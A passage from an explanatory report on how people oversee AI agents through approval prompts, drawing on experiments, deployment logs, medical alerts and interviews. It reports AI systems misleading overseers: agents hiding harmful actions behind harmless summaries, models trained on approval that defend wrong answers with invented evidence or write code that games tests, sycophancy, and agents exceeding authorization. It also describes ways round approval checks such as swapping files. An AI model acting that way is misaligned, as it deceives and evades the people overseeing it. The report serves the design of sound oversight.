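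People avoided the trap 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent, averaged over the 16 tasks. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 tasks, but their results table shows an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two. Each rate comes from only about 11 people.

Nearly half of the improvement came in tasks where the agent was probably responsible for it. In an earlier test without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the traps by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, those five are the best test of the overseers' judgment.

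| What the page did | Trap avoided, working alone | Trap avoided, overseeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected a harmful setting in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Worded a data-sharing choice confusingly | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressed for personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Made registration look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised relevant information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

On average, overseers avoided these five traps 54% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. A pause at the right moment seems to help, but overseers still fell for nearly half of the traps.

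Overseers often protected themselves by skipping a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Tang and colleagues counted this as avoiding the trap, even though it meant abandoning the task. They didn't report how often people skipped tasks that the agent was handling properly, so some of the improvement may have come with more false refusals.

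People also saw less of the page when overseeing the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, meaning that people looked at what the agent had selected and ignored the rest. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and realized they might be too small.

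The screen added to the workload by showing the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two and often missing actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues recommend putting highlights and explanations on the page itself, with simple controls to pause or undo.

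Agents can be much worse than people at resisting manipulative web pages. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* tested leading agents on 700 tasks and found that manipulative designs steered them to the bad outcome in over 70% of cases, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models were more susceptible, so a more capable agent doesn't necessarily need less oversight.

### Explanations written to mislead

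Asking the agent to explain itself can make its deception more effective. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each one, they saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

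A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading reason increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. The researchers selected the better reasons from those GPT-3 wrote, but current models write more convincingly than GPT-3, so the effect could be larger now.

Misleading explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though Danry and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. This may be because a false explanation more often contradicts what someone already believes, which leaves more room for them to change their mind.

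Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict. On an approval screen, "The auditor is an approved recipient" is true but doesn't show that the attachment is safe to send, and a careful reader might notice the gap. "The file contains one total per supplier" would justify sending it if true, but the reviewer can't check that from the reasoning alone and has to open the file.

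Independent knowledge seems to help people resist misleading explanations, but feeling knowledgeable doesn't seem to. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), when people relied on what they already knew, average trust was 5.76 with honest explanations and 4.47 with misleading ones. When they relied on the explanation itself, the difference was less than 0.1 points. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a misleading explanation.

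### Training that makes errors persuasive

Training an AI on people's approval can also make it misleading, even without an attacker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually by using a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. This training may make the model's outputs more accurate, but it may also make wrong outputs more convincing.

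*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing evaluators but hardly more accurate. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, the share of wrong answers they accepted on the passage questions rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tried. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

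Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never received the passage. When they fixed both problems and switched to a newer model in one of the three settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts were less severe.

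Wen and colleagues defended their setup in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that hiding the passage from the reward model was realistic, because people short of time can't check long passages either.

The dispute is about how the models became persuasive, so the evaluators' errors are still evidence that persuasive wrong answers fool people. The disputed setup also resembles a bad approval screen. A reward model without access to the passage can only reward arguments that sound good, much as a reviewer who can't see the contents of report.csv can only judge how the email sounds. Training an agent on such approvals rewards it for improving its descriptions instead of its attachments.

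Both sides accept that training on approval can go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes a well-known case in which an April 2025 update made OpenAI's deployed GPT-4o model extremely sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. When a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which preference data make a model more sycophantic.

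### Approving exactly what was shown

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes agents under attack that carried out harmful actions while showing the user a harmless summary. This supports Hossain and colleagues' advice to take the description on the screen from a trusted record instead of the agent's own account. The approval should also cover exactly the action shown.

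For the auditor's email, software outside the agent would read the recipient and attachment directly from the pending call. It would open report.csv, count the rows and display a sample. When the reviewer approves, the software would store the recipient, the message and a hash of the attachment (a short code computed from the file's contents). Just before sending, it would compute the hash again and stop if anything had changed, so swapping the file would cancel the approval even if the new one had the same name. Each approval should also work only once, so the agent can't reuse it.

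If an approved email links to a shared document, someone can edit the document without changing the link. An approved command can likewise run a script that the agent has since rewritten. To prevent this, the software would have to save a fixed copy of the document or script, show it to the reviewer and use that same copy afterwards.

A record of the agent's actions can also omit the most important setting on a form if the agent left it unchanged. In Tang and colleagues' tests, two agents noticed that a data-sharing box was already ticked and left it alone. A log of their clicks would not include the box. The reviewer needs to see the completed form as the website will receive it, including the defaults.

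Under strict matching, even a corrected typo would require a new approval, so the agent should finish preparing an action before requesting approval. Hossain and colleagues' comparison of approval screens suggested that reviewers may also need the relevant history, even when the details are accurate.

### Menus, forms and text boxes under deception

None of these experiments compared answer formats, so for now any ranking of the formats has to rest on inference. Tang and colleagues' overseers could only continue or skip. Danry and colleagues' participants moved a slider, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators picked one of five confidence levels, which the researchers reduced to agreement or disagreement. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether more detailed feedback would hold up better against persuasive errors.

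Fixed menu options can't carry planted instructions back to the agent, but a reviewer who believes the deception will still press "approve". Menus of specific reasons may also fail reviewers who are suspicious but don't know why. When Li and colleagues used a static notice, people noticed something in 47 attempts but correctly described the deception in only about 15. Like the "I can't tell from this screen" button, an option such as "Something looks wrong" would let reviewers hold the action without explaining why.

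Reviewers can also describe a vague suspicion in free text, but if the comment goes to the agent that is deceiving them, the agent can reply with another convincing explanation. It would be safer to send the comment to a colleague and have separate software block the action in the meantime.

A structured form could make reviewers look at the evidence. If it asks "How many rows does the attachment have?", a reviewer who believes the attachment is a "summary" still has to open the file, and software can check the answer. This only works for facts that the designer thought to ask about, and only if the agent can't fill in the field. It would also slow down the review of every honest request.

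A fair test would give three groups of reviewers the same mix of honest and deceptive requests, with a different answer format for each group, and count both the deceptive requests they catch and the honest ones they refuse.

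## What the logs of deployed systems show

Companies and hospitals have recorded far more approvals and refusals than any experiment has, made in ordinary work where mistakes have real consequences. But nobody planted requests known to be bad, so these logs show what people clicked, usually not whether they chose correctly, and seldom whether they had read the screen. The most detailed public figures for AI agents come from Claude Code. Similar records from hospitals, websites and browsers go back further.

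### What an approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users click through by reflex, and they may well do so, since the paid testers in its experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The approval rate alone doesn't establish this, because users who reviewed every request carefully would also approve 97% if the other 3% deserved refusal.

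In each row of this table, a reviewer answers 1,000 prompts and approves 970 of them.

| Bad requests among the 1,000 | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 100% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 30 | 0 | 15% | 0% |

The top row describes a flawless reviewer and the next row one who refuses at random. An employer who sees only the approval rate can't tell them apart. If the employer also knows how common bad requests are, the approval rate limits how high the catch rate can be. In the bottom row, for example, a reviewer who refuses 30 requests can't have caught more than 30 of the 200 bad ones. This limit is little help for Claude Code, since bad requests are probably rare.

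To estimate the catch rate from a log, someone has to re-examine a sample of the answers. Suppose an expert finds that a third of the refusals, or 10 per 1,000 prompts, were justified, and that 2 of 500 randomly chosen approvals should have been refusals. That second figure implies that about 4 bad requests per 1,000 prompts got through, for a catch rate of roughly 70%. Because the sample contained only 2 wrong approvals, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 96%.

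An average can also hide large differences between people. If nine users in ten approve every prompt and the tenth refuses 30% of prompts, the overall approval rate is 97%.

For these reasons, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms relying on human approval record more than the rejection rate, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit a proposal, what the screen showed them and how well they did on a sample of cases. It also recommends testing for habituation with planted bad proposals that the software blocks before they can do harm. Response times are mainly useful when they are very short, because nobody can read a page of code in one second, but a reviewer who takes 40 seconds may have been doing something else.

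Some developers use approval rates to decide when an agent can stop asking for permission. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's rule that an agent may take a type of action on its own once people approve about 95% of such requests unchanged. Irreversible or far-reaching actions would always need approval. Nobody has measured whether 95% is the right threshold, according to the guide. If reviewers approve every request without reading it, the approval rate is 100%, so the rule would give their agents the most freedom.

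Changes over time are hard to interpret too. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. If Anthropic counted the same way in August, refusals fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. The drop could come from better proposals, users becoming less careful, or a change in which users still saw prompts.

### Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts a task. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. Users have good reason to do so, because correcting a plan saves the agent from redoing work, whereas a permission prompt usually interrupts work that is going well.

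Plans may also contain more to object to. If a user finds any one step acceptable 97% of the time, and judges each step independently, they will accept every step of a 16-step plan only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). They would then reject 39% of such plans, even if they were no more critical of a step in a plan than of a single command.

A rejection may also be just a request for changes. If a user eventually approves a plan for each of 61 tasks but rejects 39 drafts along the way, the rejection rate is 39%, even though the user hasn't turned down any task. Anthropic doesn't define what it counts as a rejection. A log of what users did next would help to separate these explanations, because it would show whether they abandoned the task or typed a comment and approved the next draft.

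Developers' accounts suggest that they object mostly to the direction an agent is taking. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Reviewers can see where an agent is heading from its plan but mostly not from a permission prompt, so people with these priorities would reject many plans and few commands.

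The survey also compares how developers review an agent's code with how they approve its actions, which a log of prompts can't do. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that developers who review an agent's code carefully are not much more careful with its commands. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were a partial exception, since they reported reviewing several kinds of risky action more closely.

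A high rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users reject the right ones. In the plan-editing experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, people were easily misled by plans that merely looked plausible.

### Standing permissions

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system, and they can do almost anything the user can.

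Such rules are often much broader than they look. A rule that allows Python also allows anything a Python script can do, such as deleting files, sending data to a stranger or starting other programs. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules like the Python one, which it considers essentially equivalent. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who has written a rule has given up control over shell commands. Otherwise, about half have.

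Sixty-two percent of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Because the 25% figure is a share of sessions rather than users, a small number of heavy users could account for much of it.

The 97% approval rate covers only the actions that still trigger a prompt. If four sessions each contain 100 actions that normally need permission, and one session bypasses the checks, users see 300 prompts. At a 3% refusal rate, they refuse 9 of the 400 actions, or 2.25%. If rules automatically allowed only safe commands, the remaining prompts would be riskier on average, and users should refuse more of them. But a rule that allows Python removes prompts for dangerous commands as well as safe ones.

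Frequent prompts can reduce oversight by leading people to switch them off. Anthropic says that at Gusto, one of its customers, tiring prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred under manual approval and under automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how serious any harm was, with a 7 meaning something like deleting rows from a production database. The model separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

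Harmful actions of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of automated ones. Manually approved sessions also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In March it had warned that automated review was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed this advice kept manual approval for the systems where mistakes are most serious, which would raise the manual figure however well they reviewed. People may also have given longer jobs to the automated mode, which would bias the comparison in the other direction by creating more chances for something to go wrong in each session.

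Comparing only flagged sessions can also make two modes look different when they did the same amount of harm. Suppose the manual and automated modes each have 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and monitoring flags all the harmful ones. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among them is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 automated sessions, perhaps because blocked commands attract attention, the rate is 2.4%.

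Even under manual approval, a standing rule may have let the harmful command through without a prompt, so a person might never have seen it. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the percentages are based on, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The result agrees with Anthropic's experiment on testers, and automated review may well be safer than typical manual review, but this comparison is weak evidence that it is. A much better test would randomly assign willing users to one mode or the other and count harm in all their sessions.

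### After automated review became the default

Many users no longer see the prompts behind these figures. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed automated review as the default mode for new interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, on any plan, for anyone with a recent version. But no mode automatically approves a tool that the user has marked with an "ask" rule.

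In tests that Anthropic published in March, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a set of code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that switching to the automated reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

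The software also gets different information about each request than a person does. Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but removes the agent's explanations and the material its tools have returned. This keeps the agent from arguing for approval and keeps instructions planted in tool results from reaching the reviewer. When Anthropic left this text in, the reviewer did worse on the 52 real cases. It is not known whether people would also do better without the agent's explanation, but Danry and colleagues' experiment with misleading explanations suggests they sometimes might.

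Approval rates from before and after the change won't be comparable. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March error rates, the automated reviewer would block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so about one in six blocked actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. The agent usually looks for another way to continue after a block, but if every blocked action went to a person, that person should refuse far more than 3% of them. A lower approval rate in future logs might therefore reflect a different mix of requests rather than more careful reviewers.

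### How habits change with experience

An earlier analysis, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers Claude Code users from late 2025 to early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

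Anthropic thinks people are changing strategy, from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Some of the increase in interruptions may come directly from users switching off approval prompts, because they can then no longer object by refusing an action and have to interrupt instead. If people interrupt 12% of turns in automatic sessions and 3% in manual ones, a rise in automatic sessions from 20% to 40% of the total would raise interruptions from about 5% to 7% of turns, even if nobody became more watchful. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and those who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using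 it.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions sorted by a model, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The second most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons don't suggest that users were mainly looking for danger. Interrupting also works only if the person is quick enough.

The agent often stops on its own too, and it stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the stops Anthropic sampled, Claude was offering the user a choice between approaches it had proposed, so choosing from options the agent wrote is already a routine part of supervising it. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

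### How doctors answer prescribing alerts

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for many years. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unusual dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Overriding it is like approving an agent's action despite a warning, except that the warning is about the doctor's own choice rather than an agent's proposal.

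*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers every such alert at two Saudi hospitals over two and a half years. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, and *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that may be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. In each study, the researchers took a sample of the alerts that clinicians had overridden and used patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate.

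| Type of alert | Alerts | Override rate | Appropriate overrides in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All medication alerts, Saudi hospitals | 4,446,730 | 95.2% | 79% of 307 |
| Drug interactions, US primary care | 24,849 | 60% | 68% of 496 |
| Kidney-related alerts, outpatients | 4,120 | 78.2% | 29% of 289 |

The override rate is a poor measure of how well doctors decided. The Saudi doctors overrode the most alerts, and the reviewers agreed with most of those decisions. Doctors overrode fewer of the kidney alerts, but they usually had no good reason when they did. The samples aren't fully comparable, because the US researchers took theirs from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates.

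Alsaidan and colleagues sampled similar numbers of most types of alert, even though 80% of all alerts were for duplicate drugs. Weighting their results by how often doctors overrode each type gives about 87% appropriate overrides, which leaves roughly 570,000 inappropriate ones. This estimate depends heavily on 37 sampled duplicate-drug alerts.

Many of the duplicate alerts were pointless. A doctor who ordered 9 milligrams of warfarin by combining tablets of different strengths could set off several. Inpatient orders averaged more than three alerts per drug. Allergy alerts made up less than 1% of the total. Alsaidan and colleagues judged only 23 of 37 sampled overrides of the standard allergy alert appropriate, and only 16 of 37 for alerts about new drug allergies. Doctors dealt least well with the most serious warnings, which came in the same stream as hundreds of trivial ones.

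Sometimes doctors are right to override almost every alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 7.3% of the 382 alerts it examined were clinically relevant. The alerts were for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. A doctor who heeded exactly the relevant ones would have overridden about 93% of the alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that misfires by telling hospital doctors to verify a patient's medications before the pharmacists have done their part.

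A doctor may have made an appropriate override without reading the alert, because the record reviews measure only whether the decision was right. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread will be right whenever the alert is pointless. Similarly, a reviewer of an agent's work could score well by approving everything from a good agent.

### Reasons from a list and reasons in words

The Saudi hospitals also asked doctors to explain each override, first by choosing from a list and then, if they wished, in their own words. In 43% of cases they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. In another 38% they chose the option for giving no reason. About four in five overrides therefore had an entry in the reason field but no explanation.

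Free text did no better. Doctors typed something for only 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as "S" or "CCCC", so about one override in 1,000 had a real comment. Some of those comments explained things that no listed option could, for example that a patient was getting all their prescriptions at once because they struggled with refills due on different days.

More specific response options make logs more informative, but not necessarily more accurate. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 interaction alerts, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons were "Will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "Will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). Both are promises of later action, and a click doesn't show whether the doctor followed through.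 "I have checked the attachment" on an agent's approval form would have the same weakness unless the software also recorded whether the reviewer had opened the attachment.

The two formats can also bring out different objections. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it in 59.6% of cases, mostly by choosing to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They also wrote 98 comments. In some of these, they disagreed with the recommendation, said another doctor was responsible or complained that the alert disrupted their work. None of the listed options covered those objections, so the menu alone would have made doctors look more willing to follow the advice than they were.

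Comments like these may be more useful for repairing a system than for explaining individual decisions. *Why do users override alerts?* collected 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and, after removing empty comments, single characters and entries such as "ok", summarized them with a language model so that the hospital could improve the alerts. A company could do the same with comments on an agent's approval prompts, even if only a few reviewers write them.

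### Consent dialogs and browser warnings

Websites can vary a dialog at random and log how thousands of visitors respond, which combines the scale of a log with some of the control of an experiment. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the request was worded politely or when the button labels made clear that the decision was voluntary. Based on research in social psychology, one would have expected politeness to increase consent.

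Böhme and Köpsell argue that people have learned from countless software licence agreements to accept anything that blocks their way. In their view, a dialog that looks like a licence agreement triggers this habit, while one that reads like a real question interrupts it. If they are right, an approval prompt with the usual two buttons would trigger the same habit, and designers might get reviewers to think more by making important prompts look and read differently. But consenting isn't an error in the way that approving a leak is, so the experiment can't show whether the people who paused made better decisions.

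*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Visitors were more likely to accept tracking when the notice gave them a yes-or-no choice than when it let them choose in more detail. They were also more likely to respond at all when the notice was at the lower left of the screen.

People don't always click through browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. When the warning was that the browser couldn't verify a secure connection, they clicked through a third of the time in Firefox and 70.2% of the time in Chrome.

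Part of the gap between the two browsers may come from design. Firefox required more steps to continue, and it could save an exception, so people saw fewer repeat warnings about sites they had already chosen to trust. But the browsers also had different users, and Akhawe and Felt didn't assign the warnings at random. As with prescribing alerts, clicking through can be the right choice, because many connection warnings come from harmless mistakes by the site's owner.

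Malware warnings are rare, fill the window and leave users safe if they turn back, whereas a coding agent's prompts are frequent, look alike and hold up work if users refuse. These differences could explain much of the gap between 10% and 97%, though nobody has tested this by giving agent prompts the features of a browser warning.

A later study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), used brain imaging and eye tracking to follow the same people over a five-day week. Their attention to a warning fell as it was repeated and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded permission warnings on phones less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. A designer could vary an agent's prompts in this way with little effort.

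## What interviews, court cases and audits show

Users of coding agents reject far more plans than commands, but logs don't record what they were looking for. Interviews and workshops can provide that information. They also reveal habits that logs don't capture, such as reading an agent's plan instead of its code. They can't show how many errors those habits let through, because people describe their own work selectively and there are no planted errors to count. Official records, such as court cases and audits, cover reviewers whose employers have an interest in how they answer, a pressure that volunteers in a study rarely face.

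### What developers check instead of the code

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

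The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. One likely reason is that the developers split large tasks into small ones, which the agents finished quickly. People who give an agent a whole afternoon's work at once might need to watch more closely.

The developers interviewed talked most about reviewing finished code. Agents produced a lot of it, and developers understood it less well than code they had written themselves, so many checked something other than the code. The faults in the last column of this table are illustrations, not cases from the interviews.

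| What developers checked | What they took it to show | A fault it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's plan | How the agent did the work | A step the agent carried out differently |
| Test results | The code is correct | A requirement that no test covers |
| Summaries, file lists or function headings, at a glance | Nothing important is wrong | An error inside a function |
| In unfamiliar areas, the agent's word or a second agent's agreement | The approach is sound | A mistake that both agents make |

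Dhanorkar and colleagues cite five of their 17 participants as evidence that developers habitually trust the plan. One of the five said of the agent's intermediate steps, "I don't care what it does in between," but also said that what mattered was what the agent had done in the end, so this person may not have relied on the plan alone. The researchers also treat the effort developers put into plans as evidence that developers expect agents to follow them. This evidence is weaker, because a good plan also saves work for someone who reads all the code afterwards.

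Whether a plan is a good substitute for reading the code depends on how often agents depart from it, which the interviews can't establish. Suppose an agent carries out 100 approved plans, departs from 5 of them and makes a coding mistake in another 10. A reviewer who reads only the plans catches none of these 15 faults. If the tests expose 10 of them, a reviewer who also looks at test results still misses 5. Some developers let the agent write the tests too, so a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the code and the tests. One developer was willing to treat the code as a black box only if people took full responsibility for the tests.

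Reviewing all of an AI's output isn't necessarily safer than reviewing part of it. One developer used an agent to build and release a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A log would show a thorough review, but someone who can't recognize a fault in Go is unlikely to reject code because of one. The review was therefore close to rubber-stamping, even though the developer worked hard at it.

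How closely developers checked an agent's work also depended on who would hold them to account. One developer read and approved every line of serious projects because colleagues relied on that developer's knowledge of the code when making decisions in meetings. Another let the agent do anything on a prototype whose design nobody would care about, though both could have been using the same approval screen.

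### The effort of explaining what is wrong

Although these developers could type anything to their agents, many found it hard to say what they wanted. One compared writing a coherent prompt to writing a story, and said people try to do it in about 15 seconds. Another kept telling the agent to use Python even though that seemed obvious. A third found that agents take instructions too literally. If asked for a journey from X to Y with a stop at T, the agent would write a program for exactly that journey, whereas an experienced developer would let the user change the length of the stop.

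When explaining in words did not work, one developer wrote the crucial piece of code and gave it to the agent. Jeon and colleagues would call this a demonstration. It suggests that editing can be easier than describing for someone who knows what the right result looks like. A text box alone would have been a poor format for that developer, although it allows more answers than any other format.

Correcting an agent partway through a task often didn't work. One developer found that a redirected agent never got back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. When developers sent finished code back for a fix, they felt they had to review all of it again, because the agent might have changed other parts.

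Refusing can therefore take a lot of time, even if the button takes one click. Suppose a change takes 20 minutes to read and the reviewer finds a small fault. Refusing the change means spending another 20 minutes on the next version, when approving it would end the review. Highlighting the differences between the two versions might cut the second reading to two or three minutes.

Developers also left some of their existing controls unused. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, but another used the default mode and had hardly looked at the settings. A third couldn't choose the model, because another team had set up the agent.

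*Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, includes a survey of 21 mostly very experienced users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was that subtle bugs would pass review. Milestone check-ins would reduce how often users reread the same code, but the survey measured only whether people preferred them, not whether they would help people find more bugs.

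### Graders who went back to grading

People who oversee an AI doing their old job may start doing the job again. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) saw this in four workshops with three people each, described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The participants were computer science students and psychology researchers who had graded students' work before, but almost never with AI. They received two exercises with 41 answers each, printed on paper with a sample solution and the points an AI model had given. They had 20 minutes to check the AI's grading, or about 15 seconds per answer.

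Most of them started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their result with the AI's. They later called this inefficient, and many found it frustrating. One participant blamed the layout, saying that answers formatted like an ordinary exam had brought back old habits. On reflection, the groups preferred to focus on certain answers, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual ones, or those of students who had narrowly failed.

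In a second session, each group designed its own review screen on paper. Two of the four groups left out an accept-or-reject choice for each test and gave the reviewer a single button to finish the whole review. They wanted to avoid drawing reviewers back into grading. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them, as Beck and colleagues recommend for a different reason.

An unusual argument against menus is that a pair of buttons beside every answer implies that the reviewer should judge every answer, which isn't possible in 20 minutes. But a single button has a serious drawback, because pressing it also approves the answers that nobody opened. If 8 of the 82 grades are wrong and a reviewer checks 20 answers at random, they will see only about 2 of the wrong grades. Several groups wanted the screen to show the AI's confidence in each grade, which would help reviewers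 choose which answers to check if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The software could also record which answers the reviewer opened, so that nobody later mistakes the sign-off for a check of all 82.

The workshops by Faas and colleagues show how people understood the task and what they thought would help, after a single attempt at it. The researchers didn't measure how many grading errors people caught, and nobody tried out the paper designs.

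Participants also found some errors much more pleasant to correct than others. One concentrated on answers with full marks because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another member of the same group had a better experience looking for students whom the AI had failed unfairly, reasoning that too many points don't hurt a student. Similar feelings might help explain why the teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment left lenient grades further from the fair grade than harsh ones. A reviewer of an AI agent's work may also be reluctant to block an email that a colleague is waiting for, although two graders are weak evidence for a general pattern.

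Three of the groups wanted to talk to the AI as a colleague and share responsibility with it, and one drew it as a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that treating the AI this way could bias reviewers or make them rely on it too much. A reviewer who wants to discuss a doubtful case would probably do better to talk to a human colleague.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers get worse at their job by doing it, or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on earlier research and contains no new data.

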